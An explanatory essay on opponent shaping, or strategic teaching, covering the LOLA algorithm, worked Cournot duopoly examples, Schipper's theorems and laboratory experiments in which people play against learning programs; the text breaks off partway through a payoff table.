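# Can People Steer How Others Learn? Laboratory Evidence on Humans as Opponent Shapers

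## What is opponent shaping, and what would show that a person is doing it?

Opponent shaping means choosing actions in a repeated game both for what they earn immediately and for how they affect what another player learns to do. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers build programs that shape one another. Economists had already studied the same behaviour under the name "strategic teaching". For example, a shop may sell a product at a loss until a competitor stops stocking it, and a parent may sit through a week of tantrums so that the child learns that tantrums don't work. Researchers can test whether people do this, and how well, in controlled experiments, where they set the payoffs and often decide who or what the other player is.

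People are plausibly poor at opponent shaping, because steering someone else's learning takes a sacrifice now, a guess about how the other person adapts, and enough patience to wait for the result. Testing this hypothesis requires care about what counts as shaping, since several other kinds of behaviour look much the same from outside.

### Players who learn and players who do not

A learner is a player, human or program, whose future choices depend on what it has experienced in the game. A fixed opponent chooses moves by a rule that never changes. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might throw rock half the time, regardless of earlier rounds. Anyone who notices the pattern can exploit it by throwing paper, but they can't teach the program to play differently.

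The line between a learner and a fixed rule is not sharp, since every learning program is itself a rule that somebody wrote. Steering depends on whether the other player's behavior responds to one's own. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) froze a neural network's weights, so that experience could not permanently change it. Within a single game of 100 rounds, the network still inferred what kind of opponent it faced and adjusted its play. A second network, trained against the frozen one, learned to extort it, drawing out cooperation on unfair terms. The frozen network therefore counts as a learner here, because its play responded to its opponent's.

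A player's myopic best response is the move that would earn her the most if the other player repeated his last move. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The Stackelberg payoff, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is what a player earns by committing to the action that is best for her, given that the other player will best-respond to it. The reason to shape another player is the difference between this payoff and what she earns at a Nash equilibrium. At the equilibrium she has no reason to change her strategy if the other player keeps his, but a learner may change his in response, so she may gain by giving up some earnings now to influence what he does later.

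### Where the idea comes from

The machine-learning term goes back to LOLA, a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues designed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) to fix a known failure in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two standard reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their behaviour step by step to raise their own reward, end up defecting against each other. Each treats the other as a static part of its surroundings, and such a program is called a naive learner in the literature.

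Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V¹ and V² for the long-run payoffs that those strategies produce. A naive learner in the role of player 1 changes θ¹ so as to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead raises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇<sub>θ²</sub>V²(θ¹, θ²).

Here Δθ² is the opponent's next learning step, which he takes in the direction that increases his own payoff, and η is the step size. This step depends on θ¹ because the opponent's payoff depends on how player 1 plays. LOLA therefore computes how a small change in player 1's strategy would change the opponent's step, and moves θ¹ in the direction that makes this change benefit player 1. In calculus terms, LOLA differentiates through the opponent's learning step.

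An earlier method also predicted the opponent's next update, but only to find a best response to it. Foerster and colleagues stress that LOLA instead tries to influence the update. The same distinction applies to people. Someone who predicts how a partner's behavior will change and adjusts in advance is only forecasting, whereas a shaper alters how it changes. In their experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) and so cooperated, while pairs of naive learners ended up defecting against each other. Foerster and colleagues use "opponent" for convenience to mean any other player, without implying hostility.

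Later methods drop parts of this procedure. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, skip the imagined update and make an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the opponent when their past interactions have gone well for the agent, and less likely when they have gone badly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that shaping can lead both sides to a better outcome but can also be used to exploit the learner.

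Economists studied opponent shaping before LOLA, under the name "strategic teaching." Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, added teaching to a model of how people learn in games. Their later paper, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, models one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. Some long-lived players are myopic, while others anticipate how the short-lived players will adjust and "teach" them, to their own long-run advantage. A teacher gives up payoff now to change how a learning opponent plays, which raises her own payoff later. This is what LOLA does, although the teacher has no gradients and cannot observe her opponent's thinking.

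### A worked example: the firm that overproduces

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same good, and each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's choice. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) used this game in an experiment with computer opponents. The market price was 109 minus the firms' total output, and each unit cost 1 to make, so a firm that made q units while its rival made r earned (108 − q − r) × q.

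The myopic best response to a rival who made r units is (108 − r)/2. If both firms make 36 units, each is best-responding to the other, so this is the Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296 a round.

Now suppose the rival always plays the myopic best response, and the first firm's owner jumps from 36 units to 54. The rival still produces 36 units that round. The price drops, and she earns (108 − 54 − 36) × 54 = 972, which is 324 less than before. Next round, the rival responds to the 54 units he has just seen by cutting his output to (108 − 54)/2 = 27. From then on she earns (108 − 54 − 27) × 54 = 1,458 a round, which is 162 more than at the equilibrium.

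| Round | Her output | Rival's output | Her profit | Running balance against staying at 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 36 | 972 | −324 |
| 2 | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | −162 |
| 3 | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | +162 |

She has recovered the sacrifice by the end of the third round and is ahead from the fourth. Over 40 rounds she earns 5,994 more than she would at the equilibrium. The 1,458 is her Stackelberg payoff, the most she can earn by holding to a single output (here 54) while the rival best-responds. The rival's profit falls from 1,296 to 648 in the first round, then settles at 729.

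If she had always known what the rival would produce that round and made the best reply to it, but ignored the effect of her own output on his next choice, she would have ended up producing 36 units and earning 1,296 a round. The extra 162 she earned each round came entirely from influencing his choices.

The sacrifice continues after the first round. Once the rival is down at 27 units, her best reply for that round is 40 or 41 units, which would earn her 1,640, or 182 more than staying at 54. If she switches, the rival sees her at 41 and goes back up to 33 or 34, and she earns only about 1,100 when she returns to 54. A teacher has to resist this small temptation every round, and people might well fail even if they had the right idea at the start.

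A rival who remembers only one round is about the simplest learner possible. Others adjust more slowly. Under a rule called fictitious play, a player best-responds to everything the other has done so far, which in this game means best-responding to the other's average quantity. Suppose such a player has seen one round at 36 units before she jumps to 54. After one round at 54, the average is 45, so he cuts back only to 31.5, and her second round earns 1,215, still less than at equilibrium. (The arithmetic allows half-units for simplicity.) Her cumulative loss reaches 405 before it begins to shrink, and she comes out ahead only in the ninth round. It takes longer if the two have a long history at 36.

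The same move backfires against a rival who copies whichever output earned more in the last round, as some players do. After she jumps to 54, he sees that she made 972 and he made 648, so he also produces 54 units. The price then equals the cost, and both earn nothing. A would-be shaper therefore needs both patience and some idea of how her rival learns.

Teaching can even require a move that is worse for the teacher in every single round, whatever the other player does. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena chooses between b and c, and Colin between a and b. If Colin plays a, Rowena earns 16 from b and 15 from c; if he plays b, she earns 13 from b and 9 from c. So c is always the worse choice for her. Colin prefers to answer b with b (13 for him rather than 12) and c with a (7 rather than 6). In the only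 equilibrium, both play b and earn 13 each. If Rowena keeps playing c, she earns 9 per round until Colin adapts and 15 afterwards, while he ends up with 7. If he adapts at once, she loses 4 once compared with the equilibrium and gains 2 in every later round, so she again breaks even in the third round.

Schipper generalises from examples like this to any learning rule that ignores the opponent's payoffs and reliably leads to equilibrium when everyone follows it. He proves that a player who faces such a learner can do better by teaching than by following the rule herself, securing at least the Stackelberg payoff on average across games. The result concerns long-run averages and assumes that the teacher knows the learner's payoffs or has a memory long enough to work them out from his behaviour. It does not show whether human players find this advantage in practice.

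### Four tests

An observer who sees a player produce 54 units does not know why she did it. Four things would together make a good case that she is shaping her partner:

1. She bears a present cost, earning less this round than her best reply to the partner's current behaviour would earn.
2. The partner's later behaviour changes, and it changes because of what she did.
3. She later gains, by more than the sacrifice cost her.
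4. The behaviour disappears when the partner cannot learn.

If a person gives up earnings to influence a partner, but stops doing so when the partner cannot learn, that is evidence that she is trying to shape the partner's learning. The partner's change in behavior and her later profit are evidence that the attempt worked. Attempt and success should be judged separately because a person may clearly try to teach and still fail, perhaps because her partner is an imitator or because she gives up in round two.

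Requiring that a person give up some immediate payoff is a strict standard. Sometimes the move that teaches the partner also earns the most right now, and an experiment then cannot distinguish a shaper from someone who never thinks past the current round. Evidence that relies on visible sacrifices will therefore miss some shaping. This seems acceptable, since the alternative is to credit people with foresight whenever things turn out well for them.

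The word "because" is also needed in the second test, since a partner who learns partly at random may drift to a low output by himself, and the person playing against him will then earn a lot without having steered anything. The top scorer in the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues got lucky in this way. Researchers can see what a program would have done by running it again against a different sequence of moves, but with a human partner they need a comparison group.

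### Behaviour that looks like shaping

Exploiting a fixed pattern is the easiest case to separate from opponent shaping. If a rival makes 27 units every round regardless of what the other player does, the most profitable response is to make 40 or 41 and collect 1,640. This requires no sacrifice, does not change the rival, and continues for exactly as long as he cannot learn. A rival fixed at 36 units is more useful to experimenters. Making 54 units against him gives up 324 in profit every round, or 12,960 over 40 rounds, and never earns anything back, so a shaper who knows he is fixed has no reason to try it.

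Persuasion is harder to tell apart from opponent shaping because it does change the other person's behaviour. Suppose she announces before the first round that she will make 54 units whatever he does, and the rival believes her and makes 27. She then earns 1,458 from the start. She may even be giving up profit, since 41 units would have earned her more against his 27. But he has learned nothing from play, since his output changed before he had seen any of hers. The announcement would have worked equally well on a rival she meets for only one round, where strategic teaching has no purpose.

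The same goes for merely thinking about how someone will reply. Colman and Stirk (1998), in *Stackelberg Reasoning in Mixed-Motive Games*, had 100 people play twelve simple two-by-two games. Players significantly favoured the choice that does best if the other player finds the best reply to it, in the games where choosing this way led to an equilibrium. This is evidence of strategic reasoning, which a teacher needs, but it doesn't show that anyone can guide a partner's learning over time.

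Reciprocity is the behaviour most easily confused with opponent shaping. Someone who returns favours and punishes slights will often give up some payoff, change her partner's behaviour and benefit from the change later. The LOLA agents also converged on tit-for-tat, so a shaper and a person who just believes in fair dealing could make the same sequence of moves. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) draws a helpful distinction between two kinds of memory. An agent playing tit-for-tat needs a record of the current game to see what its partner has just done, whereas following how the partner is learning requires a record across many games, over which the partner's strategy changes.

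With people the cleanest separation comes from a partner who cooperates in every round no matter what. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lee and colleagues use, cooperating with such a partner pays 3 and defecting pays 5. A self-interested shaper has nothing to teach him and takes the 5. A reciprocator goes on repaying kindness with kindness. (A partner who always defects is no use for this purpose, because both types defect against him.)

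A competitive player can also look like a shaper. In the opening round, a leader who produces 54 units earns 972 and her rival earns 648, so a player who cares mostly about beating the other firm will like the move even though it costs her money. She would still like it if the rival's output were fixed at 36. The final round gives another clue, because there is no later behaviour to influence. A shaper whose rival produces 27 should therefore cut her output from 54 to about 41 units and earn an extra 182. A player who stays at 54 to the end may be competitive, or may just have fallen into a habit.

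The remaining alternative, trial and error, is the hardest to rule out. A player who repeats whatever has paid would usually miss the profit in the duopoly, because producing 54 units at first earns her 972 instead of 1,296. If she sticks with 54 for a few rounds, out of curiosity or inattention, she discovers that it comes to earn 1,458 and stays there. By then she has borne a cost, changed her rival's behavior and gained from it, without thinking about how he learns. Even the fourth test does not distinguish her from a shaper in the long run, since against a fixed rival she would lose money and eventually give up.

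If a shaper is told that her new rival is a program that makes 36 units whatever she does, she won't try 54 at all, while a trial-and-error player will stop making 54 only after losing money. Changing the game also distinguishes the two. If the price becomes 73 minus total output, the equilibrium falls to 24 units each, and the best output to hold against a best-responding rival falls to 36. Someone who understands why 54 worked can calculate the new best output before playing a round, while someone who found 54 by trial and error has to search again.

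## Do people exploit computer opponents that learn?

When the partner is a program, the experimenter knows exactly how it learns, whereas with a human partner they can only guess. They can therefore work out what a good teacher could have earned against the program. Psychologists and economists have run experiments with such programs since the 1960s.

### What theory says a teacher can gain

Schipper calls a learning rule "uncoupled" if it ignores the opponent's payoffs, as myopic best response and fictitious play do. His theorem about the gains from teaching covers uncoupled rules that, with a suitable partner, reach a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one in which no player randomises.

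In the proof, Rowena plays as if her payoffs were different. In the game between Rowena and Colin from the previous section, she gets 13 at the equilibrium and 15 if she can get Colin to answer c with a. A second game is the same for Colin, but c gives Rowena 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9. In that game c is her better choice whatever Colin does, so two learners who always find the equilibrium must settle on c and a. Colin's rule doesn't use her payoffs, so he can tell the two games apart only by how she plays. If she plays the first game exactly as she would play the second, he ends up at a and she gets 15.

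Schipper shows that the trick works in almost every two-player game with an equilibrium of this kind. The teacher picks the action she would most like to commit to, then plays as if her payoffs made that action always best. The game between Rowena and Colin is a simplified version of the Cournot duopoly, in which Schipper kept only the outputs 27, 36 and 54 and rounded the profits.

In some games, a player still gains nothing by teaching an opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, no fixed strategy earns more than the equilibrium payoff against an opponent who best-responds to it. Several of the experiments below used zero-sum games.

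Rowena also has to know what Colin wants, or she cannot work out which action to commit to. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied a steerer who lacks this knowledge. Their learner is a "no-regret" learner. Regret compares what the learner earned with what he would have earned from the single best fixed action, chosen with hindsight. If the steerer plays x<sub>t</sub> in round t, the learner plays y<sub>t</sub>, and u is his payoff, his regret after T rounds is

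max<sub>y</sub> Σ u(x<sub>t</sub>, y) − Σ u(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>).

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the other player does, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a steerer who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, get as close as she likes to the Stackelberg payoff. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method guarantees this if she doesn't know his payoffs and knows only that he is a no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steerer uses, some no-regret learner will keep her below the Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games, because she can't work out his payoffs accurately from how he plays.

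The steerer can succeed if she knows more about how the learner learns. In one example, the learner has only two actions and always adjusts in the direction that raises his payoff. The steerer can then spend a small share of the rounds finding out which of her strategies make him prefer each action. Afterwards she commits to a strategy slightly on the safe side of her estimate, to allow for a small error.

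People in the duopoly experiment described next had an easier time knowing the rival's payoffs, because they knew its costs and the price formula and saw its profit after every round. But it was harder for them to know how the rival learned, because nobody had told them.

### Five programs in a duopoly

Dürsch and colleagues recruited 681 people, 50 of them for a laboratory in Bonn and the rest over the internet. Each played 40 rounds of the duopoly against a program. Laboratory subjects then played the same program a second time, and internet players could come back as often as they liked (one of them played 31 times). All of them knew that the other firm was a computer following a fixed algorithm. The program followed one of five rules:

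- Best response: make the output that would have been best against the person's last output.
- Fictitious play: make the output that is best against everything the person has done so far.
- Imitation: copy whichever of the two outputs earned more in the last round.
- Reinforcement learning: choose at random, favouring outputs that have earned a lot so far, and their close neighbours.
- Trial and error: move output by four units each round, carry on in the same direction if profit rose and turn back if it fell.

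Subjects in a pilot study had guessed the programs' rules too easily, so the experimenters added noise to the programs' choices. The first three programs missed their target by a couple of units in a typical round, and the trial-and-error program moved in the wrong direction one time in five.

People earned substantially more than the program under every rule except imitation, but outearning the program is a weak test. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 a round against best response, fictitious play and trial and error. They earned clearly less than that against reinforcement learning, and against imitation they earned less than half of what they made against the first three rules. Fictitious play was the most successful program, and its profit settled above 1,000. Returning players did better, and on average they beat the equilibrium profit against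 best response and fictitious play.

People's results varied most against the reinforcement learner, and nine of the ten highest scorers had played against it. Its choices are partly random, and in some games it got stuck by chance at a very low output, which left most of the market to the person. The top scorer averaged 2,117 a round this way and described the strategy, in German, as a "rule of thumb".

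### How many people were teaching?

Dürsch and colleagues looked for signs of teaching in how much people produced. They counted a player as a leader if she produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program's rule | People's mean output, internet / laboratory | Program's mean output, internet / laboratory | Leaders among first-timers | Leaders among repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
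| Best response | 52.0 / 48.7 | 27.8 / 29.3 | 19% | 32% |
| Trial and error | 49.0 / 38.5 | 32.1 / 35.0 | 14% | 25% |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 / 41.3 | 31.9 / 33.8 | 13% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 / 42.8 | 35.7 / 37.6 | 15% | 14% |
| Imitation | 46.4 / 40.3 | 48.4 / 45.4 | 15% | 11% |

They conclude that strategic teaching "occurs frequently". The figures for first-timers don't support this very well. High output is self-defeating against the imitator, because the program copies the 50 units and both firms then earn 400 a round. Yet 15% of first-timers kept their output at 50 or more for nearly the whole game, about the same share as against programs that cut their output in response. A shaper would have noticed that the imitator was not cutting its output and tried something else. So a good part of this "leadership" looks like a general taste for high output, perhaps from a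 wish to beat the machine.

The change among people who came back is better evidence. The share of leaders rose by more than ten percentage points against best response and against trial and error, where leading works, and fell slightly against imitation, where it doesn't. It didn't rise against fictitious play, where leading also works but the reward comes late. This is consistent with people leading when the reward comes quickly. But internet players decided whether to return and could ask for the same type of opponent again, so the repeaters are self-selected.

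The definition also misses some teachers. Someone who watched the rival for five rounds and then switched to 54 for the remaining 35 would not count as a leader. At least a quarter of first-timers experimented early on, meaning their outputs varied at least twice as much in the first ten rounds as in the last thirty. The share was above 40% against the two slowest-moving programs, fictitious play and trial and error. Some of these people may have gone on to teach without being counted as leaders.

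### The four-quantity cycle

Against the best-response program, a player can do better than hold 54 units if she varies her output. In a later proof Schipper found the optimal pattern, which is to repeat the outputs 108, 68, 54 and 41. Against a best-responder without noise, it works out like this:

| Her output | Rival's output | Her profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33.5 | −108 | −33.5 |
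| 68 | 0 | 2,720 | 0 |
| 54 | 20 | 1,836 | 680 |
| 41 | 27 | 1,640 | 1,080 |
| Average | | 1,522 | 432 |

She floods the market with 108 units, which pushes the price to zero, and both firms lose money. The rival responds by making nothing in the next round. She could then make 54 units as a monopolist and earn 2,916, but the rival would return to 27 units a round later, and alternating between 108 and 54 averages only 1,404. By making 68 instead, she gives up 196 of the monopoly profit but keeps the rival down to 20 units in the next round. She lets it recover in stages, takes a good profit at each stage, and then floods the market again. This cycle averages 1,522 per round, 64 more than she would earn by always making 54.

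The best-responder's low average here shows that it isn't a no-regret learner. If it had produced 27 units every round, it would have averaged 533 against the same cycle instead of 432. Its regret therefore grows by about 100 a round for as long as the cycle continues, which the definition of a no-regret learner rules out.

One internet player found almost exactly this cycle, repeating 108, 70, 54 and 42 with small variations, which gives an expected 1,520 a round. The player played three times against the best-response program and left two comments, "tried to trick him" and then "tricked him".

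This is the clearest case of opponent shaping in the experiment. In the flooding round, the player could have made about 37 units and earned nearly 1,400 points, so she sacrifices close to 1,500 points, and she does this every fourth round. The flooding leads directly to the rival's exit, and her profits over the next three rounds more than make up for the loss. A player who only repeated moves that had just been profitable would be unlikely to keep choosing the one move that loses money. Neither would a player who mainly wanted to beat the rival in each round, since she loses 108 points by flooding and the rival loses only about 34. The player never faced a rival that couldn't learn, so the last of the four tests remains open, but the comments leave little doubt about her intention.

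Dürsch and colleagues say that such sophisticated patterns were not very frequent, so the case is little evidence of what people typically do. It does show that a person given only the rules of the game can work out a nearly optimal way to steer a simple learner.

### Why nobody could exploit the imitator

The imitator is arguably the simplest of the five programs, and it was the only one to out-earn its human opponents. The reason is a piece of algebra. If she makes q units and the rival makes r, the difference between her profit and the rival's is

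(108 − q − r)(q − r) = (r − 54)² − (q − 54)².

So the firm whose output is closer to 54 units earns more in that round, even when the firms produce so much that the price falls to zero. An imitator copies the more successful output, so apart from noise, its own output never moves further from 54.

In the laboratory the imitator started at 40 units, and without noise it would never have produced less, whatever the person did. Her best steady reply is 34 units, which earns 1,156 a round, well below the equilibrium profit. If she produces more to intimidate the imitator, it copies her. If she produces less to invite cooperation, it stays where it is, because it is earning more than she is. She also can't get far ahead of it, since each lead she takes moves it closer to 54 units and leaves less room for further leads. Her total lead over all 40 rounds can't exceed (54 − 40)², or 196 points.

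Noise makes things slightly worse for her, because random moves towards 54 tend to persist. In the experiment, the profits of both sides fell over time, and even the best players didn't reach the equilibrium profit.

Schipper's theorem does not apply to imitation, because an imitating program uses its opponent's profit as well as its own and so is not uncoupled. Rowena's pretence fails against such a program because its input includes what her moves actually earn her.

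Some people did learn about the imitator. Only 1% of first-time players produced 30 units or fewer in each of the first five rounds, but 16% of repeat players did. Dürsch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to collude by people who had seen how quickly the program copies high outputs. Producing so little was sensible, but 30 units against a rival's 40 earns 1,140, only 16 less than the best reply. Because these players gave up so little profit, their choice is weak evidence that they were trying to teach the program.

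### Internet players and paid players

Average output was 48.7 units on the internet and 42.3 in the laboratory. The two groups also had different incentives. Laboratory subjects received a euro for every 9,000 points, while internet players competed only for a place on a public list of high scores.

Dürsch and colleagues ran two more groups in the laboratory to separate the two explanations. One group received a flat 10 euros and averaged 47.7 units. The other group were unpaid volunteers and averaged 48.5. Neither differed significantly from the internet players, so payment by results lowered output, and the location made no detectable difference.

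This could mean that people teach less when money is at stake, although the stakes for teaching were tiny. A player who holds 54 units against a noiseless best-responder gains 5,994 points, worth about 67 cents. Switching from that to the optimal cycle would add less than 30 cents.

Paid players also seem to have distinguished more between opponents. They averaged 48.7 units against the best-responder and 40.3 against the imitator, while the gap on the internet was under six units. They adjusted in the right direction, since high output is profitable against the best-responder but backfires against the imitator. However, the laboratory figures are rough, with about ten people per program, and people could have adjusted this way just by noticing which outputs had been profitable.

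A second internet group could see only the previous round instead of the whole history. Their average output was also slightly lower than that of the other internet players. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that a longer record of how the rival has reacted makes teaching easier.

### Programs that barely react

Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, came to a less flattering view of people. They first had pairs of people play one of two simple games for 100 or 200 rounds, and fitted two learning programs to the data. One was a reinforcement learner, and the other used "experience-weighted attraction", a rule that also takes into account what the unchosen actions would have earned. New pairs then played each other for 23 rounds. Then the experimenters replaced each person's partner with a program, without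 telling them.

The programs detected when people strayed from equilibrium, and in most cases the programs shifted their play in the right direction in a very regular way. The shifts were too small to increase the programs' earnings. People did not exploit this slow drift. Shachat and Swarthout wrote in the summary of a 2002 draft that human play did not vary significantly with the type of opponent.

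The later version is rightly more cautious, because people played similarly against programs and against other people in many cases, but not in all. Shachat and Swarthout compared how often people chose each action against the two kinds of opponent, in six combinations of game, role and program. Three comparisons showed no difference, two showed a clear one (p = 0.005 and p = 0.001), and one was borderline (p = 0.061). Both clear differences were for the same role in the same game.

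Of the two games, only Gamble-Safe let a player gain by teaching the opponent. The other, Pursue-Evade, was zero-sum, so committing to a strategy could not earn more than the equilibrium payoff against a best-responder. In Gamble-Safe, each player has a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0. The row player's gamble pays 2 if the column player also gambles, and the column player's pays 2 if the row player plays safe. At equilibrium, both gamble half the time and earn 1 on average.

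If the column player gambles at random slightly less than half the time, a row player who best-responds will always play safe, and the column player will earn almost 1.5. But the reinforcement program did not best-respond. In Shachat and Swarthout's data, the program in the row role gambled at a rate of about 7% plus two-thirds of the human's rate. If we treat this as the program's reaction to a steady opponent, a column player could average at most about 1.14, by gambling about a third of the time. A human row player facing the program could expect no more than about 1.05.

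So a perfect teacher would have gained between 5% and 14%, and the opponent's reactions were hard to see through the randomness. People's failure to find this gain is weak evidence that they can't teach. A few may even have found part of it. In the column role, 9 of the 12 people who faced the program gambled less than half the time, whereas 7 of the 15 who faced a person gambled more than half the time. A teacher would also have gambled less against the program, but this is the borderline comparison mentioned above, and it includes far too few people to settle anything.

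### Beating fictitious play

People do much better against programs whose next move they can predict. Coricelli's 2001 experiment used a zero-sum card game in which each player shows one of four cards. At equilibrium the person wins 40% of the rounds. The opponent was a fictitious-play program, and one of its two versions had a built-in bias, the assumption that people tend not to play a certain card twice in a row. Shachat and Swarthout report that people won significantly more often against both versions than people win against each other, although the figures for human pairs came from other studies.

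The paper describes two similar experiments. Messick (1967) found that people earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, and even more when the program remembered only the last five rounds. Spiliopoulos (2008) tried several variants that followed their rule 80% of the time and played the equilibrium strategy otherwise. People could generally exploit these too, and played differently against different programs.

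These successes against learning programs don't show that people were shaping the programs. Fictitious play tends to repeat the same move for long stretches because each new round changes the overall record only slightly. A person who notices the streak can pick the winning reply each time without giving up anything in any round. She profits by predicting what the program will do, which the previous section distinguished from influencing it. A cleverer player might deliberately build up a misleading record of moves and then exploit it, but we can't tell from total winnings whether anyone did this. We would need round-by-round data showing that people accepted likely losses to set up later gains.

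The contrast with Shachat and Swarthout's own programs suggests that a learner is easier to exploit when its reactions are strong or regular. People profited from such programs but failed to exploit those that drifted slowly and chose at random. Messick's program reacted faster and was more profitable to play against when it remembered only five rounds. In the duopoly, people gained an edge over the best-responder almost at once but over fictitious play only gradually.

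### Could trial and error explain the results?

A player can earn more than the program without foresight. Schipper has shown that, in games such as this duopoly, an imitator that makes occasional random mistakes can manipulate a best-responder. This follows from the algebra above. Suppose the imitator makes 40 units and the best-responder 34. The imitator is closer to 54, so it earns more and keeps its output the same. If it then raises its output to 46 by mistake, the best-responder cuts back to 31. The imitator still earns more, so it stays at 46, and the best-responder has become the follower without the imitator planning ahead.

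Dürsch and colleagues used a more demanding benchmark. They simulated a player who always knows the program's next move, including any noise, and makes the best reply to it, but ignores how her output will affect the program later. People don't know this in advance, so they can match this player's profit only by influencing what the program does in later rounds. On average, repeaters earned more than this player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. They earned less than she did against fictitious play and much less against imitation.

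This is good evidence that people changed the programs' behaviour and profited from the change, although luck and self-selection probably account for some of the effect, especially against the reinforcement learner. It doesn't show that people planned this, because someone who tried a high output on a whim, saw the best-responder cut its output and carried on would also beat the simulated player.

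There are signs that many people played in roughly this way. Dürsch and colleagues compared each person's outputs with what each learning rule would have chosen in her place. Reinforcement learning came closest on average, followed by trial and error and the even simpler rule of repeating one's last output. All of them predicted play better than the assumption that people would hold the Stackelberg output throughout. The comparison slightly understates teaching, since a person who holds 55 units for 40 rounds also fits "repeat your last output" perfectly. One player did this against the best-responder and finished 57th overall.

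The experiment lacks a fixed opponent, which would have separated shapers from players who simply like high output. The imitator is the closest comparison, since people can't teach it to produce less, and the leaders among first-time players didn't give up against it. There seems to be no direct replication that adds this control. Christoph March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people can often exploit the programs, but exploiting a program need not involve changing what it learns.

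He also finds that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computer players are involved. The duopoly data are consistent with this. Dürsch and colleagues compared their subjects with those in an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which people played a very similar duopoly against each other. Those players produced about 9% less than the equilibrium output, whereas people facing programs produced 33% more, or 17% more in the paid laboratory sessions. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may hold back against each other out of fairness or fear of retaliation, or because they expect a human to be harder to fool than a machine.

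## Do people teach other people in repeated games?

When both players are human, the evidence for teaching has to come mostly from the teacher. She should expect her partner to react to her moves. She should also give up earnings to influence him, and do so less if she won't meet him again. Economists have looked for this pattern in two ways. Some fit a model that includes teachers to people's moves and check whether it predicts better than a model without them. Others ask players before every move what they expect their partner to do, which shows when a player knowingly chooses a move that earns her less in that round.

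### A model with learners and teachers in it

Camerer and colleagues took the first approach, with a model that combines adaptive players, who respond only to their own experience, and sophisticated players, who predict what everyone else will do.

An adaptive player attaches a number, called an attraction, to each of her actions and updates it after every round:

A<sub>j</sub>(t) = [φ N(t−1) A<sub>j</sub>(t−1) + w<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub>(t)] / N(t).

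Here π<sub>j</sub>(t) is the payoff action j gave her in round t, or would have given her if she had chosen it. The weight w<sub>j</sub> is 1 for the action she chose and usually less for the others. φ sets how quickly old experience fades, and N(t) measures how much experience she has built up. She chooses actions with high attractions more often. This is the "experience-weighted attraction" rule that one of Shachat and Swarthout's programs followed.

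Sophisticated players come in two kinds. The myopic ones forecast the next round and make the best reply to it. The farsighted ones are the teachers, and they compare whole plans for the rounds ahead. A teacher chooses the plan a = (a<sub>t</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>) with the highest discounted value

V(a) = Σ<sub>s=t…T</sub> ε<sup>s−t</sup> Σ<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(s | a) u(a<sub>s</sub>, k),

where u is her payoff, ε is the weight she gives to the next round relative to this one, and P<sub>k</sub>(s | a) is the chance that her partner plays k in round s if she follows the plan. Teaching enters through P, because the partner's later choices depend on her earlier moves. If they didn't, the best plan would just be the best reply in each round.

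In the duopoly from the first section, moving from 36 units to 54 costs the leader 324 immediately and gains her 162 in every later round. In a long game, the move is worth more to her than staying at 36 if ε is above two-thirds. A less patient player would not teach the rival, even if she understood him equally well.

Camerer and colleagues estimated the model on two kinds of experiment. One was the beauty contest, in which players each pick a number and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average wins. The other was a repeated trust game in which players are unsure about each other's motives. The extended model described and predicted behaviour better than the purely adaptive one.

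The trust game is the more relevant of the two. Suppose a borrower meets one lender after another. In the standard theory of reputation, the lenders suspect some borrowers are honest by nature, and a dishonest borrower repays for a while to pass for one of them. In the teaching model, the lenders only have to notice that lending has been profitable, and the borrower repays to keep it that way. Camerer and colleagues found the teaching model predicted play better than a version of the standard theory that allows for noisy choices.

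This evidence is indirect because the model uses only people's moves. Anything that makes people deviate from the adaptive rule in a suitable direction can look like teaching. A borrower who repays because she thinks people should repay their debts looks much like one who repays to encourage future lenders to lend. The larger model also has more parameters, so how well it predicts is better evidence than how well it describes the data. But even good predictions don't show that people had the foresight the model assumes.

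### Asking players what they expect

One way round this problem is to measure expectations directly. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, ran an experiment in Paris with 76 people, none of them trained in game theory. Each played 30 rounds of a duopoly cut down to three outputs. Players saw only the letters X, Y and Z, but these stood for medium output (the level at which neither firm leads), high output (the leader's) and low output (the follower's). The row player's payoff comes first:

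| | Column: medium | Column: high | Column: low |
|---|---|---|---|
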